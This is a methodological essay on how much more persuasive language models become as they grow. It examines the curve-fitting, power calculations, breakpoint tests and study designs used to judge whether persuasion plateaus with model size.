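Two curves can predict nearly the same results for every model in an experiment but different results for the next, larger one. In the invented table of shapes, the log-linear and S-shaped rows differ by at most half a point between 0.1 and 100 billion parameters, but by 2.1 points at 1,000 billion. In the single-message experiment, one model's average has a standard error of 1.3 to 2 points when it includes noise from people, messages and models. With an experiment of that kind, it would be hard to tell the two rows apart between 0.1 and 100 billion parameters.

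Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well five curves fit the single-message data, in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered. They used the best-fitting curve to forecast that much larger models will persuade only slightly better than the ones they tested.

### The five curves

The table shows each curve in its standard form, with as many parameters as the published AIC and BIC imply. *N* is model size in billions of parameters, and *y* is the average attitude of a model's readers.

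| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b ln N | a: attitude at 1 billion; b: points per natural-log unit |
| Power law | y = aN^b | a: attitude at 1 billion; each tenfold increase multiplies y by 10^b |
| Saturating growth | y = cN/(h + N) | c: ceiling; h: size at which y is half the ceiling |
| Logistic | y = c/(1 + e^(−b(N − m))) | c: ceiling; m: size at which y is half the ceiling; b: steepness |
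| Log-logistic | y = c/(1 + (m/N)^b) | the same three, on a logarithmic size axis |

The last three curves are closely related. Replacing N and m in the logistic formula with their logarithms gives the log-logistic, and fixing b at 1 in the log-logistic gives saturating growth. The S-shaped curve in the table of shapes is a log-logistic with a ceiling of 8, a midpoint of 1 billion and b = 0.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted all five by nonlinear least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between people's answers and the curve. For most such curves, no formula gives the best parameter values, so a computer has to search for them. *Module 11 Nonlinear models*, an online course text, warns that the search is sensitive to its starting values.

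The curves were fitted to attitudes, not to persuasive effects. This choice greatly affects the shape of a power law but not that of a log-linear curve, because subtracting the control group's average only moves a log-linear curve down. Suppose attitudes average 55 points in the middle of the size range and rise by 1.26 points per natural-log unit. A power law with that height and slope stays within about a quarter of a point of a log-linear curve over the whole range. A power law in the persuasive effects, with a height of 5.77 points and the same slope, would rise above the log-linear curve by about 2 points at the small end and 3 at the large end. The power law fitted to attitudes is therefore almost log-linear, and its similar fit is little evidence of whether persuasive effects follow a power law.

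Saturating growth has the opposite problem, because in this form it starts from an attitude of zero at size zero. If readers of the smallest model average 50 points and the ceiling is 58, the formula puts more than nine-tenths of the rise below 1 billion parameters, so the curve rises very little among the larger models. The two best-fitting curves also have a ceiling, so the poor fit is evidence against this formula rather than against a ceiling.

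A good fit for the log-logistic curve doesn't show an inflection either. On a logarithmic axis, the curve's inflection is where the attitude is half the ceiling, so a ceiling around 60 points puts it at an average attitude of about 30. If readers' attitudes average near the middle of the scale, as they should on issues chosen to avoid extremes, no model's average is close to 30. The data then cover only the upper part of the S, where the curve flattens throughout.

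### How the fit measures rank them

A curve with an extra parameter can usually fit the data more closely, even if the extra bend only reflects noise. AIC and BIC therefore start with the *deviance* (−2 ln *L* in their formulas), which falls as the fit improves, and add a penalty for each estimated parameter. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and, with about 19,500 readers, 9.9 for BIC.

In leave-one-model-out cross-validation, the researchers remove one language model, fit the curve to the other 23, and measure how far its prediction is from the average attitude of the removed model's readers. They repeat this for all 24 models and average the errors.

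The table gives the published results, with AIC and BIC as distances from the best value. Lower is better in every column.

| Curve | Quantities estimated | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Logistic | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| Log-linear | 3 | 9.4 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Power law | 3 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | 3 | 95.4 | 87.6 | 3.17 |

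Only saturating growth is clearly worse than the rest on all three measures. The log-logistic curve's advantage over the log-linear curve depends on the measure. The log-logistic curve has a deviance 11.4 lower, but it uses one more parameter. AIC's penalty for that parameter is 2, which reduces the advantage to 9.4, and BIC's is 9.9, which reduces it to 1.5.

Researchers often raise *e* to half of such a difference to get a rough ratio of support for the two curves. This ratio favours the log-logistic curve by about 110 to 1 using AIC and about 2 to 1 using BIC. The log-linear curve also has a better BIC than the logistic one. Hackenburg and colleagues fairly describe the improvement as "not dramatic".

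The cross-validation errors can't distinguish between the top four curves. Even predictions from the true curve would miss each model's average because of who read its messages, which messages it wrote, and the model's own peculiarities. Given the published variance components and the 30-point spread between people, the mean absolute error would be about 1.4 points and the root-mean-square error about 1.8. The four curves' errors range from 1.39 to 1.51, so noise alone could account for nearly all of each error.

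Cross-validation also hardly tests extrapolation, because the two commercial models share the top position on the size axis. When one is left out, the other still constrains the curve there. A stricter test would remove both and predict their results from the models with up to 72 billion parameters.

### Counting people or counting models

The AIC and BIC calculations count each reader as an independent observation. But the experiment has only 24 models, and the quirks of a model and its thirty messages affect everyone who reads them. If Claude 3 Opus writes unusually well for its size, its 2,400 readers will report higher attitude scores, and the calculations will count those scores as 2,400 independent pieces of evidence for a higher curve at 300 billion parameters.

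The variance of a model's average has three components. Variation between people contributes 900/*n*, where *n* is the model's number of readers. Variation between its 30 messages adds 3.42²/30, or 0.39, and the model's own departure from the curve adds 0.98², or 0.96. The table shows the totals for the approximate group sizes given earlier.

| Models | Variance, people only | Variance, all three sources | Ratio |
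|---|---|---|---|
| 14 small | 2.57 | 3.92 | 1.5 |
| 6 medium | 1.11 | 2.46 | 2.2 |
| 4 largest | 0.38 | 1.73 | 4.6 |

The understatement is worst for the four largest models, which most influence whether the curve appears to flatten. They account for half of the readers, so they get half of the weight in the fit. If the weights reflected all three sources of variance, these models would get 28 percent.

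A rough correction divides the difference in deviance by the factor by which the variance is understated. If that factor is 2, the difference falls from 11.4 to 5.7, and subtracting the penalty of 2 gives an AIC advantage of 3.7. The ratio of support is then about 6 to 1, down from 110 to 1. With a factor of 4.6, the value for the largest models, the AIC advantage is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.3 to 1.

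This correction is only an illustration. No single factor is right for all 24 models, and a proper analysis would refit every curve with the variance components included. The correction may also be too harsh. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the variation between models around a log-linear line, so if the true curve bends, some of that variation is really error from fitting a straight line to it. If all of it were, only people and messages would count as noise, and the factor would be 1.15 for the small models and 2.0 for the largest, as in the milder correction.

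However, the confidence interval for the variation between models extends to 1.77 points. At that value, the factor for the largest models would be about 10, and the log-linear curve would have the better AIC.

BIC's penalty also depends on what counts as an observation. Counting 24 models instead of 19,500 people lowers the penalty per parameter from 9.9 to 3.2. With this lower penalty, the log-logistic curve would lead by 2.5 points under the milder correction, while the log-linear curve would lead by 0.7 under the harsher one.

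The size assumed for the commercial models also affects the result. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 300 billion, the AIC advantage of the two S-shaped curves over the others grew to 15 to 25. The larger assumed size moves the two largest models to the right without changing their effects, which necessarily makes the curve look flatter at the top. Dividing by 4.6 would still leave an advantage of about 2 to 4 over a curve with one fewer parameter.

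However, the study measures size by *active* parameters, the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and some models have many more parameters in total. An unconfirmed total of 1.7 trillion may therefore be the wrong number for the axis. The evidence for flattening depends heavily on two models, and nobody outside the companies that made them knows their active parameter counts.

### What it costs to detect a bend

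A more direct test adds a quadratic term, the square of log size, to the regression. This term's coefficient is negative if the curve bends downward. Hackenburg and colleagues ran this test in the same random-effects meta-analysis that produced their main slope, so it allowed for variation between messages, models and issues. Neither the quadratic term nor a cubic one significantly improved the prediction.

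To interpret that result, one has to know how large a bend the test could have found. Suppose K models are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, and rescale the axis so that the smallest model is at x = −1 and the largest at x = 1. Each model's estimated effect misses the curve by a typical distance s. For many models, the variance of x is 1/3, so an average slope of b lies this many standard errors from zero:

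b√(K/3)/s

Now let the true curve be a parabola that rises steeply at first and becomes flat exactly at the largest model. Its slope at any point is b + 2cx, where c is the coefficient of x². Setting the slope to zero at x = 1 gives c = −b/2. The variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9, or 4/45, and x² is uncorrelated with x on an evenly spaced axis. The bend therefore lies this many standard errors from zero:

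(b/2)√(4K/45)/s = b√(K/45)/s

Setting the two expressions equal shows that detecting the bend with the same power as the slope takes 45/3 = 15 times as many models. The bend is hard to detect because a straight line fits such a parabola closely. If the total rise is 10.5 points, as the published slope implies for this range of sizes, the parabola is only 0.9 points above the best-fitting line in the middle and 1.8 points below it at each end.

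A curve that stops rising earlier departs further from a straight line. If persuasion rises with slope β up to the middle of the logarithmic range and then stays constant, the best-fitting straight line has slope β/2 and the quadratic coefficient is −15β/32. Putting these values into the same formulas gives a ratio of 256/60, so detecting this plateau takes about **4.3 times as many models** as detecting the upward trend.

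Weaker bends require far more models to detect. If the slope at the largest model is half the average slope instead of zero, the quadratic coefficient is half as large, and detecting it requires 60 times as many models as detecting the trend.

| True shape | Models needed, relative to detecting the trend |
|---|---|
| Flat from the middle of the range | 4.3 times |
| Flat exactly at the largest model | 15 times |
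| Half the average slope at the largest model | 60 times |

The single-message experiment had far more power than it needed to detect the trend on its ten issues. With issues treated as fixed, the slope of 1.26 has a standard error of 0.15, so it is 8.4 standard errors from zero. Dividing 8.4 by √15 gives 2.2 standard errors for the parabola's bend, which means a little under 60 percent power. Dividing 8.4 by √4.3 gives 4.1 standard errors for the halfway plateau, which means about 98 percent power.

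Many of the experiment's models cluster in the middle of the size range, with a few far out at each end. This suits the test slightly better than even spacing, because it helps in comparing the middle with the ends. Repeating the calculation with the actual model sizes and unequal group sizes raises the power for the parabola to about 70 percent and leaves it near 99 percent for the plateau. If the bend varied between issues by the same proportion as the slope does, power for the parabola would fall back to about 60 percent.

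The non-significant quadratic term is good evidence that persuasion did not stop rising at around 5 billion parameters, the middle of the range. It is weak evidence against a curve that levels off at the size of the largest models, because the test would miss such a curve 30 to 40% of the time. It is even weaker evidence against the log-logistic curve that Hackenburg and colleagues preferred. Judging by its forecasts beyond 300 billion parameters, that curve still has roughly half its average slope at the largest models, and the test would detect a bend that small only about a quarter of the time.

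The two analyses of the same data don't contradict each other. One treated readers as independent and found a bend, while the other accounted for grouping by message, model and issue but had too little power to confirm or rule out a bend of that size.

### A straight line against a flexible curve

In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a straight line on the logarithmic axis with a generalised additive model (GAM), instead of choosing between named curves. A GAM is a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. The fitting method penalises unnecessary bends, so the curve can come out almost straight.

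They judged both by leave-one-out prediction. For each estimated effect, they calculated how much probability the line or curve would give to the observed value if it were fitted without that value. They then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total is called the *expected log predictive density*, and higher is better. A difference of 1 between two totals means that the one with the higher total gave the observed values 2.7 times as much probability overall.

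| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 22 | Line | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| Uniformly tuned | 12 | Flexible curve | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer-tuned | 10 | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |

Hackenburg and colleagues preferred the line in all three cases because the flexible curve never fit *significantly* better. This convention is reasonable for choosing a simple description, but it makes the line the default, so a small or noisy study will nearly always end up with one.

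For the uniformly tuned models, which allow the cleanest test of scale, the flexible curve predicted better. Its lead of 2.48 means it gave the observed effects about 12 times as much probability. The lead is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold, but a standard error calculated from 12 predictions is unreliable. When the researchers filled in dropouts' missing answers with their earlier attitudes, the lead shrank slightly, to 2.22.

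The published effects also suggest that the curve's slope falls as models get larger. The three smallest models were less persuasive than the fitted line predicts, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Five of the seven estimates in the middle lie above the line, and both estimates for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, lie slightly below it.

A parabola fitted to these 12 estimates curves downward, with a curvature about 1.7 standard errors from zero. The fit gives each study its own baseline and assumes a scatter of 0.7 points between models. The parabola's slope falls from roughly 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute at the smallest model to 0.9 at the largest. These numbers are rough, but they are no reason to prefer a constant slope of 1.83.

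The line's better performance among developer-tuned models has little to do with scaling. Its slope is only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so the line is nearly flat. The result shows that a flexible curve has no advantage over a line on these ten scattered points, as one would expect when developers' post-training causes much of the scatter.

For all models together, the line's advantage over the curve is only a fifth of its standard error, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for either one.

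The rule for evenly spaced models gives a rough estimate of the power to detect a bend in these data. The slope for all models is 5.9 standard errors from zero, so a parabola that became flat exactly at Grok-3, the largest model, would have a bend of about 1.5 standard errors. A test of the quadratic term would detect that bend about a third of the time. For the uniformly tuned models, the power is about 60 percent. The studies did not find a bend, but claiming that the curve is straight would require an equivalence test with a stated margin for the bend.

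### What the curves forecast

The choice between these curves matters because they give different predictions for larger models. Hackenburg and colleagues extended their curves from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion and 30 trillion. The next table gives the predicted gain in percentage points for a single message, compared with a model of 300 billion parameters. The log-linear row is calculated from the published slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

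| Curve | 3 trillion | 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | under 1 | 1.25 |
| Log-linear | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Power law | – | perhaps 5 |

The article gives the power-law figure as an upper value without naming a size, so the figure presumably belongs to the largest one. This forecast is below the log-linear one, even though a power law bends upward on a logarithmic axis, because the two rows come from different fits. The slope of 2.9 comes from the meta-analysis, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues fitted the power law to individual answers, where the four largest models have half the weight. A log-linear curve fitted in the same way would probably predict a little under 5 points at 30 trillion, slightly less than the power law.

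A power law in the persuasive effects would rise much faster. If a model with 300 billion parameters had an effect of 10 points and every tenfold increase in parameters multiplied the effect by 1.5, as in the table of shapes, the effect would be 15 points at 3 trillion parameters and 22.5 at 30 trillion. Nobody has shown that persuasion follows such a curve. This section includes it only because "power law" can mean two very different forecasts.

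The choice of curve adds about as much uncertainty to the forecast as the slope does. If the log-linear curve is right, the confidence interval for its slope puts the gain at 30 trillion parameters between 3.0 and 8.6 points. The log-logistic curve forecasts a gain below 3.0 points, which the interval doesn't account for because it is calculated for a straight line.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the difference between 1 and 5 points could decide an election, and they ask for more research to distinguish the curves. They also note that the log-logistic shape agrees with recent theoretical work in other domains, but that work is about how language models learn from examples in a prompt. It gives little reason to expect the same shape when model size changes and the outcome is people's attitudes.

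A news article about the study from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, was more definite. It said that models with 3 trillion parameters "or more" might gain less than 1 percentage point and called this "hardly a game-changer". The forecast for 30 trillion is 1.25 points, so "or more" is slightly wrong. More importantly, the article gives only the best-fitting curve's forecast and omits the 5 points predicted by a curve with a similar cross-validation error. It also says that "if we know the ceiling, we can prepare", although the log-linear and power-law curves have no ceiling.

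Hackenburg and colleagues described a persuasiveness ceiling of approximately 12 percentage points in the preprint, before the curves with a ceiling appeared, although their main result there was a log scaling law. The journal article repeats the figure. Twelve points may sensibly describe the most persuasive messages in the experiment, but a log-linear curve would eventually exceed it.

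## What it takes to show a bend or a plateau

To show that models stopped becoming more persuasive at 100 billion parameters, a study needs one test of whether the slope changes at that size and another of whether it is about zero beyond it. A good fit for a flattening curve does not show that persuasion stops rising or where it stops.

### Testing for a breakpoint

*Segmented regression* fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

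effect = a + β₁x + β₂(x − ψ)₊

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of model size and ψ is the breakpoint. The term (x − ψ)₊ is a model's distance above the breakpoint, or zero for models below it. The slope is β₁ before the breakpoint and β₁ + β₂ after it. In the invented breakpoint curve from the table of shapes, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is −2, so at 10 billion parameters the slope drops from 2 points per tenfold increase in model size to zero.

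A researcher who names the breakpoint in advance can fit this equation by ordinary regression. Usually the breakpoint also has to come from the data. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes software that finds it in four steps:

1. Guess a breakpoint.
2. Fit both lines, with an extra term that allows a gap between them at the guess.
3. Divide the gap by the change in slope, β₂, and move the guess by the result.
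4. Repeat until the gap is close to zero.

The standard error of the breakpoint is the standard error of the gap divided by the size of β₂, the change in slope, so the location of a slight change is very uncertain. Muggeo's example has a large change in slope, nearly 12 times its standard error. Among 30 groups of mothers of different ages, the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome starts to climb at 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.7 years.

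Muggeo also shows how to force one of the lines to be flat, which reduces that standard error to 0.55 years. A persuasion researcher could do the same above a suspected breakpoint, but the fit would then assume the plateau and could not be evidence for it.

Searching for the breakpoint makes the ordinary significance test invalid. If the true curve is straight, each location the software tries is another chance for noise to look like a bend, and the software picks the location that fits best. Formally, standard theory does not apply because a straight line has no breakpoint to estimate (Piepho and Ogutu, 2003, *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*). According to Muggeo, the ordinary test has a false positive rate of 15 to 25 percent instead of 5.

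The statistician Robert Davies devised a correction. The researcher calculates the usual test statistic for β₂ at several fixed locations, of which five to ten are normally enough. If M is the largest value, ignoring signs, an upper bound for the two-sided *p*-value is

p ≈ 2 × [Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and V is the sum of the changes in the statistic from each location to the next. Suppose five locations give 0.5, 1.4, 2.2, 1.6 and 0.9. Then M is 2.2 and V is 3.0. The ordinary *p*-value for 2.2 is 0.03, but the corrected one is 0.13. With values that start and end at the same levels, the peak would have to reach about 2.7 to be significant.

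With only about twenty models, the researcher also needs a small-sample version of the method, because the large-sample version gives *p*-values that are too small when there are few observations (R Documentation, *Testing for a change in the slope*). Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended the method to linear models with unknown residual variance.

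The next table gives the estimated power of a breakpoint test in the single-message experiment. The calculation assumes that persuasion rises steadily and then levels off, and that the best-fitting straight line through this curve has the published slope. It uses the sizes of the 24 models, allows for variation between people, messages and models, and treats the ten issues as fixed. The last column uses the threshold of 2.7 from the example.

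| Size at which persuasion stops rising | Power if named in advance | Power after a search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 billion | 75% | 47% |
| 100 billion | 23% | 7% |

A break near the frontier matters most for forecasts, but it is the hardest to detect because few models lie beyond it. The experiment's only models above 100 billion parameters were the two commercial ones, and their different post-training could itself produce a break.

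### Turning points that come from the formula

A quadratic curve that bends downward eventually peaks and falls, so it cannot level off and stay level. On the logarithmic axis, the quadratic that best fits the five values of the invented breakpoint curve peaks at about 150 billion parameters and falls to an effect of 4.8 points at 10,000 billion. Those five values contain no noise and no decline, so the predicted decline comes entirely from the formula.

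Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this problem in a study of AI use and creativity with 188 pairs of employees and supervisors. The study's quadratic regression suggested that moderate AI users were the most creative. But 38 percent of the employees scored between 1 and 2 out of 7 for AI use, and creativity rose steeply in that range. The curve bent down among heavy users mainly because the quadratic had to fit that steep rise. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the apparent decline among heavy users disappeared.

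Small models could distort a persuasion curve in the same way. If persuasiveness rises steeply as models learn to write coherent text, a quadratic fit may show a decline among frontier models because of the data from models below 1 billion parameters.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) proposes fitting one line to the low values of the predictor and another to the high values. The test counts the relationship as reversing only if both slopes are significant and have opposite signs. The Robin Hood procedure sets the boundary to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. Unlike in segmented regression, the lines do not have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. After a reader found a case with about 20 percent false positives, Simonsohn added standard errors that allow the noise to vary with the predictor. Persuasion experiments need these too,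 since small models often have far fewer readers than large ones.

In the creativity study, the two-lines test gave no support for a reversal (*p* = 0.81). Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) reports that quadratic regressions can wrongly find a U-shape in a logarithmic curve 100 percent of the time. A researcher who fitted a quadratic to persuasion against the raw number of parameters could therefore conclude that the largest models persuade less, even if persuasion rises linearly with the logarithm of that number.

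The two-lines test can support a claim that persuasion declines beyond some model size, but not a claim that it levels off. This is because a non-significant second line may be flat, or there may be too few models to detect its slope.

### Breaks beyond the largest model

No test can find a break that lies beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied this limit with a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

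y = a + bx^(−c₀)(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity being scaled, such as model size, and y measures performance. The constant a is the limiting value, b sets the height of the curve, c₀ its first slope, c₁ the change in slope, d the location of the break, and f how gradual the break is. The segments are nearly straight on log-log axes when a is small.

In a benchmark of scaling curves, the formula gave the best extrapolations for 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. But in one of its hardest cases, it needed data from past the break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed data up to 415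 examples, almost exactly where the break occurred.

Adding participants to a persuasion study would therefore not help researchers predict a sharp break in the trend. Persuasiveness could be flat across today's models and still rise in later ones, or it could rise steadily now and then plateau.

Caballero and colleagues also found that data from below a sharp break are often useless for predicting what happens above it. If persuasion has such a break at the point where models begin to write coherently, including the smallest models would make the slope look more precise without improving the forecast for larger ones.

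In their examples, a broken curve fitted to seven model sizes accurately predicted performance at the eighth on some of GPT-3's language tasks. On many others, results varied so much between training runs that the fit would have needed considerably more than seven sizes. Persuasion results are noisier still, and researchers normally have only one training run of each model.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most extrapolation methods produce a single best estimate, and instead produces a probability distribution over possible continuations. This is better for forecasting because it shows the uncertainty. But before a sharp break occurs, the probability assigned to it still has to come from assumptions about how common such breaks are.

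### What a plateau claim has to exclude

To claim a plateau, a researcher has to state the smallest slope that would matter and then show that the data rule out slopes of that size or larger. This is equivalence testing applied to a slope.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a nearly flat slope among developer-tuned models, 0.32 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Its interval, from −1.18 to 1.85, includes both zero and 1.83, the slope for the uniformly tuned models. The result is therefore compatible with no gain from scale or with a gain as large as the uniformly tuned models', so it doesn't establish a plateau.

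A one-sided test is slightly more lenient, because a plateau claim has to exclude only slopes above the margin. At the 5 percent level, the upper limit would be about 1.6 points, so the data could support a claim that the slope is below 1.6, but few people would call that a plateau.

Excluding smaller slopes would take many more models. Suppose the true slope is zero and new models have the same spread of compute and the same scatter as the existing ones. The analysis would then need about 37 estimates instead of 10 to have 80 percent power to exclude a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, and about 150 to exclude a slope of 0.5 points.

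The estimate is imprecise partly because the developer-tuned models cover a narrow range of compute. The analysis gives each study its own baseline, so the slope comes from comparisons within studies. In each study, the largest of these models had between 12 and 81 times the compute of the smallest, compared with about 5,000 times among the uniformly tuned models in the first study. Based on the published compute figures, the narrower spread alone would make the standard error 1.8 times as large. Greater scatter around the line roughly doubles it again.

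### A difference between groups of models

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the two groups have different slopes. The slope was 1.41 points lower among developer-tuned models, with an interval from −2.76 to −0.13. This is good evidence that the slope differs between models with different post-training, but it doesn't show a plateau, which would require the slope to fall as size increases while post-training stays the same.

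Differences in post-training can flatten a line of persuasion against scale even when scale helps every model. In the second study, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to about 9 when participants saw the highest-rated of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the training compute. A line through those two results would be flat or falling, although larger models were clearly more persuasive when they all had the same tuning.

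A real plateau at the frontier could also contribute to the difference between the groups. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest uniformly tuned model, had about as much training compute as GPT-4o, and every model above that level was developer-tuned, so the interaction cannot separate the effect of very large scale from that of developer post-training. Separating them would require models above that level with the same post-training as the smaller ones.

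### The argument from task completion

The single-message experiment gives a reason to expect a plateau, independent of the curve's shape. Larger models scored higher for task completion (legible text, on topic and on the correct side), and once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for that score, size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The two frontier models already scored the maximum of 3. If larger models are more persuasive only because they complete the task more reliably, models larger than those two should be no more persuasive.

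The scores seem sound. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 percent of their judgements, and GPT-4 then matched the human ratings 96 percent of the time. None of the other features they examined, including message length, readability, and moral and emotional language, significantly predicted persuasiveness.

The causal claim is much less secure, and Hackenburg and colleagues softened it between versions. In the preprint, they wrote that scaling appears to increase persuasiveness "only to the extent" that it improves task completion, and they expected an "imminent ceiling". In the journal article, they call task completion a potential mediator, a step through which size may affect persuasion, and write that this inference "should be held lightly". The task completion score may be a proxy for something else that improves with size, such as the quality of the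 arguments.

Adjusting for task completion also makes the slope for model size harder to estimate, because the two rise together. If their correlation were 0.8, the slope's standard error would grow by about two-thirds. The slope could therefore have lost significance partly because the estimate became less precise.

A measure that has reached its maximum can also hide further differences, since a dull but coherent message and a brilliant one both score 3. The conversation experiments suggest that such a score can miss differences in the number of checkable factual claims. That number explained an estimated 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions and 75 percent among developer-tuned models, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. A 200-word message has much less room for more claims than a conversation does, so the argument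 for a ceiling is more plausible for single messages.

A more direct test would measure the effect of size only among models that can all do the task. The single-message experiment had 15 models with at least 6 billion parameters, a cutoff that excludes the models most likely to fail. The slope across these 15 would have a standard error of about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in size, with the issues treated as fixed. Even if persuasion had stopped rising with size, the experiment could reliably have excluded only slopes above 1.7 points.

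### Limits in the scale and in people

A curve can also flatten because the attitude scale ends at 100 or because people resist further persuasion. A better model would then produce no larger effect, even if it wrote better messages.

The upper limit of the attitude scale probably causes little flattening at the effect sizes seen so far. Suppose participants' starting attitudes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of 29 points, close to the experiment's 30. If a message pushes everyone up by 12 points but nobody can go above 100, the average rises by 11.3 points. A slightly stronger message would add 0.88 points per extra point of push. If attitudes were instead spread evenly from 60 to 100, the average would rise by only 10.2 points, and a slightly stronger message would add 0.7 points per extra point of push. For this reason, both sets of experiments used issues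 on which average opinion was moderate, at least in their main tests of model size.

Psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded are harder to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard limits of this kind. Their results show that the average conversation was not close to such a limit. Among participants who initially disagreed, the average effect was 15.2 points, but the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training reached 26.5.

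Comparing formats helps identify what causes a plateau. If larger models stopped producing more persuasive messages, but conversations with the same models on the same issues still moved people further than the messages did, neither the response scale nor human resistance could fully explain the plateau. If every format and every persuader stopped at the same level, a limit in the participants or the response scale would be more likely.

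### Separating two forecasts at the frontier

Suppose a future study compares models of 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters. The log-linear curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points for a single message, and the log-logistic curve predicts about 0.9. To detect this 2-point difference with 80 percent power, the study needs to estimate the gain with a standard error of 2/2.8, or 0.71 points.

With 2,400 readers and 30 messages per model, people, messages and models give each estimated effect a variance of

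0.375 + 0.390 + 0.960 = 1.725

With K models at each size, the variance of the gain is 2 × 1.725/K. Setting this equal to 0.71² gives K = 6.8, so the study needs seven models at each size. That means 33,600 readers, more than the whole single-message experiment recruited.

The number depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes the original calculation as described.

| Change | Models needed at each size |
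|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Unlimited readers per model | 6 |
| Standard deviation between models of 1.77 points, the top of its interval | 16 |
| Conclusion extends beyond the ten issues tested | 32 |
| Conclusion extends beyond the issues tested, with 30 issues | 10 |

The last two rows assume that the gain varies between issues as much as the slope did in the original experiment. If the flatter curve is right, the gain may vary less, in which case the study would need fewer models.

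A study with seven models at each size could reject the log-linear forecast without establishing a plateau. If the true gain were 0.9 points, a typical 95 percent interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.3 points. That would exclude the forecast gain of 2.9 points but still allow a gain of 2 points. Even if the true gain were zero, the study would need about 22 models at each size to show that the gain is below 1 point.

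Finding comparable models may be harder than finding participants. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their largest models, and their post-training methods differ. The effects of the four frontier models in the last conversation experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If models at both sizes varied that much, the study would need 12 models at each size instead of seven.

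## Designs that gain power without more participants

Researchers can make a scaling study more precise without adding participants. The uncertainty in its estimates comes from variation among people, messages, models and issues, and most design choices reduce only one of these sources. Measuring attitudes before the message helps most when comparing two models, because differences among people are usually the largest source of noise in that comparison. Adding issues helps most when estimating a slope.

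### Asking for attitudes beforehand

The gain from asking beforehand depends on how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. If ρ is the correlation between the two, adjusting for the earlier answer by regression leaves a variance of

σ²(1 − ρ²)

The number of participants needed falls by the same factor. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25 percent, 0.8 by 64 percent and 0.9 by 81 percent. If British answers were as widely spread as American ones, the remaining spread of 15.5 points in the conversation experiments implies a correlation of about 0.86.

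Subtracting the earlier answer is less efficient than adjusting for it, because subtraction leaves a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8 the difference is small, since subtraction leaves 0.40σ² and adjustment leaves 0.36σ². At 0.4, subtraction leaves 1.2σ², which is more than the σ² left by ignoring the earlier answer.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found across six studies that asking participants the same question twice gave much the same treatment effects as asking once, with greater precision. Many researchers had avoided asking twice because they feared that people would stick to their first answer.

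*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) is a larger replication, with six experiments in each of three samples and 13,163 US adults in total. Asking the outcome question twice shrank the effects by 20 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 percent). Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measures for most studies because the median standard error fell by 49 percent.

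Three of the six experiments gave each person only one version of the treatment, as persuasion studies do. In these three, the effects shrank by 21 percent and the median standard error by 41 percent. The resulting gain in power equals that from having 1.8 times as many participants. It would have been 2.9 times if the effects had not shrunk.

If every model's effect shrinks by a fifth, the slope does too, which makes slopes harder to compare between studies. The slope was 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters in the single-message experiment, which measured attitudes once, and about 2.5 points in the conversation experiments, which measured them twice. Correcting the conversation slope for a 20 percent shrinkage would raise it to about 3.1, above the single-message slope.

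If shrinkage grew with the size of the effect, it would be more harmful because it would flatten the upper end of the curve. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first measurement for a random subset of participants.

Moving the two questions further apart doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues varied the number of survey items between the questions, and each extra item reduced the estimated effect by about 1.4 percent of the average.

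*Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the extra questions don't cause participants to drop out. By the formula above, measuring opinions before treatment still increases precision if the share of participants lost is smaller than ρ². A study could lose up to 64 percent of its participants at a correlation of 0.8, but only 9 percent at 0.3.

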